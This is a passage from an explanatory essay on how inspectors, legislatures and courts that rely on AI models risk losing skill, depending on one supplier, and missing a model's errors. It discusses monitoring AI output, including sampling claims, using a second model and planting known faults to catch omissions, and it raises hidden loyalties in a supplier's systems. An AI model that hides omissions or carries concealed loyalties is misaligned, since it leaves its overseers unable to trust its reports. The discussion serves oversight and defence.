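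The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the researchers did not measure, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Three months is too short to show whether the doctors would have adapted. The study included only 19 doctors, and all were already very experienced, so it cannot show whether people who learn the job with AI from the start would ever acquire the skill.

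If the fall does reflect a loss of skill, ordinary work without AI was apparently not enough to prevent it. The doctors still did many examinations without AI in the second period, and those are the ones the study measured. An inspectorate that wants to keep its inspectors in practice might therefore need to treat unaided work as training, with someone checking the results and telling inspectors what they missed.

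Looking for growths on a screen is also quite a different skill from deciding whether to believe a company's account of its reactor, and inspectors could lose one and keep the other. The Hugging Face reviewers could still recognise a poor argument from an analysis agent, but they had too little time to look at all the arguments, and more practice would not have solved that.

### How easily can an overseer change supplier?

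Depending on AI in general is less of a problem than depending on one company's AI. Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, and says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. As long as that continues, a legislature that falls out with one supplier can switch to another and lose little in quality.

An overseer could also use an open model, one whose developer publishes its files so that anyone can run a copy on their own computers. A supplier can't switch off a copy the overseer already has, raise its price or read the questions the overseer asks it. But open models tend to lag behind the best closed ones.

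How much that gap matters depends on the work. A model somewhat behind the best can probably summarise a plant's maintenance records well enough. It would be a worse choice for investigating the most advanced agents, since even analysis agents about as capable as the agents they were studying struggled with the Hugging Face transcripts. Bodies that oversee AI companies would therefore lose the most quality by avoiding those companies' models, though they also have the strongest reason to avoid them. An open model would still have had one clear advantage in the review of those transcripts, because it could have run inside OpenAI's offices without sending confidential records to a rival.

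Overseers could also have fewer AI systems to choose from. Cotra thinks that if AI begins to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large lead in ability. She would like the law to require companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party verifying that they comply. Overseers could then at least buy the models the company uses. She also considers keeping several companies at a similar level, but points out that a closer race would leave each of them less time to make its models safe.

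Even when equally good models are available, changing supplier takes work. Staff have to learn the new model's weaknesses, and security officials have to approve it. An overseer that has never tried a second model will not know how long this takes.

### Who depends on whom

In August 2025 OpenAI offered US federal agencies a year's use of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. Less than a week later, Anthropic offered Claude for $1 to all three branches of government, including Congress and the courts. Google then offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency.

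Such prices don't measure how much an agency depends on the supplier, because a cheap resource can still be critical. That dependence becomes clear when the offer expires. Suppose a congressional committee has spent a year building its research around one company's model and then has to decide whether to support a law the company opposes. The company sets next year's price and decides whether to renew at all, and the committee's staff may think about this even if the company makes no threat.

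But there is no evidence that the offers changed any official's decision, and the companies had an obvious commercial reason to seek new customers. Competition between the companies also protects the buyer. A committee would end the year of low prices in a better position if it had used two of the models rather than only the first one offered.

A dispute in early 2026 showed that a large customer can have a lot of power over its supplier. The Pentagon was already using Claude and wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that label in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately after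 the order.

The Pentagon could take a hard line because it had alternatives to Claude. Yet the president gave it six months to phase Claude out, so even a customer with enormous resources could not easily switch at once. Each side needed the other, but the government would have needed Anthropic more if no other company had offered a comparable model.

A small regulator or a court could not put similar pressure on a supplier, and might even be harmed when others do. A company that has seen the government punish another supplier might hesitate to help a congressional committee investigate the government, especially if most of its public contracts come from the executive branch.

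The dispute also raises the question of whether suppliers should act as overseers themselves. Anthropic's two exceptions worked like a veto over certain uses of its model, until the government switched to other suppliers. According to Forethought's policy paper, companies are poorly placed to police what governments do with AI, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data about how officials use it. Without that data, a supplier has little chance of noticing a breach.

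### Rotation and monitoring when AI does the work

Rotating staff helps when the problem is a personal relationship, but much less when every inspector asks the same model the same questions. A new inspector may be more suspicious than her predecessor, but if the model missed a cracked valve in the plant's records for him, it will probably miss it for her too. She may also trust the model more than he did, because she has never done the work without it.

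Changing the model comes closer to the purpose of rotation. But a second model helps only if it catches faults the first one misses, and Cotra expects companies to train their systems in broadly similar ways. An overseer should therefore test whether two models make different mistakes before it pays for both.

*AI-Enabled Coups* similarly recommends that armed forces develop their AI with systems from several independent companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems cannot spread to all the forces' AI. It also recommends giving auditors and legislatures access to advanced AI, and letting auditors examine a model's internal workings and training data.

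Each remedy deals with a different part of the problem:

| Measure | Would it reveal the model's mistakes? | Would it help if the supplier withdrew? |
|---|---|---|
| New staff who use the same model | Seldom | No |
| A second supplier | Yes, where the two models disagree | Yes |
| An open model on the overseer's own computers | Yes, where it disagrees with the main model | Yes, for work it can do well enough |
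| Regular practice without AI | Yes, if staff compare the results | Yes, for the work that people can finish in time |
| Independent checks on a sample of the model's advice | Yes | No |

When two models disagree, someone has to decide which is right. If nobody in the inspectorate can read a pressure log, a second model will reveal a problem that the inspectors can't solve. They would probably have to ask the plant's engineers, which is what they bought the software to avoid. It is therefore worth paying for inspectors to practice without AI, even if the software is nearly always available.

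Overseers who cannot read all the evidence can still check the model's advice. The Hugging Face reviewers manually checked the most important claims as best they could and tried to make the analysis agents present their evidence clearly enough for a person to judge it. They also looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each of 100 random messages, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

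An inspectorate could do something similar with a model's report on the plant. If 5 per cent of the report's claims are false, a person who checks 60 randomly chosen claims against the original records has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. The inspectorate should require a citation to the records for each claim, because otherwise checking 60 could take months.

This method finds false statements but not omissions, which may be more serious. The Hugging Face reviewers were missing central parts of the story until near the end. A monitor can test a model for omissions, as with human inspectors, by hiding known faults in old records and checking whether the model reports them. The monitor should do this without the supplier's help and repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model, because the new version may miss things the old one caught.
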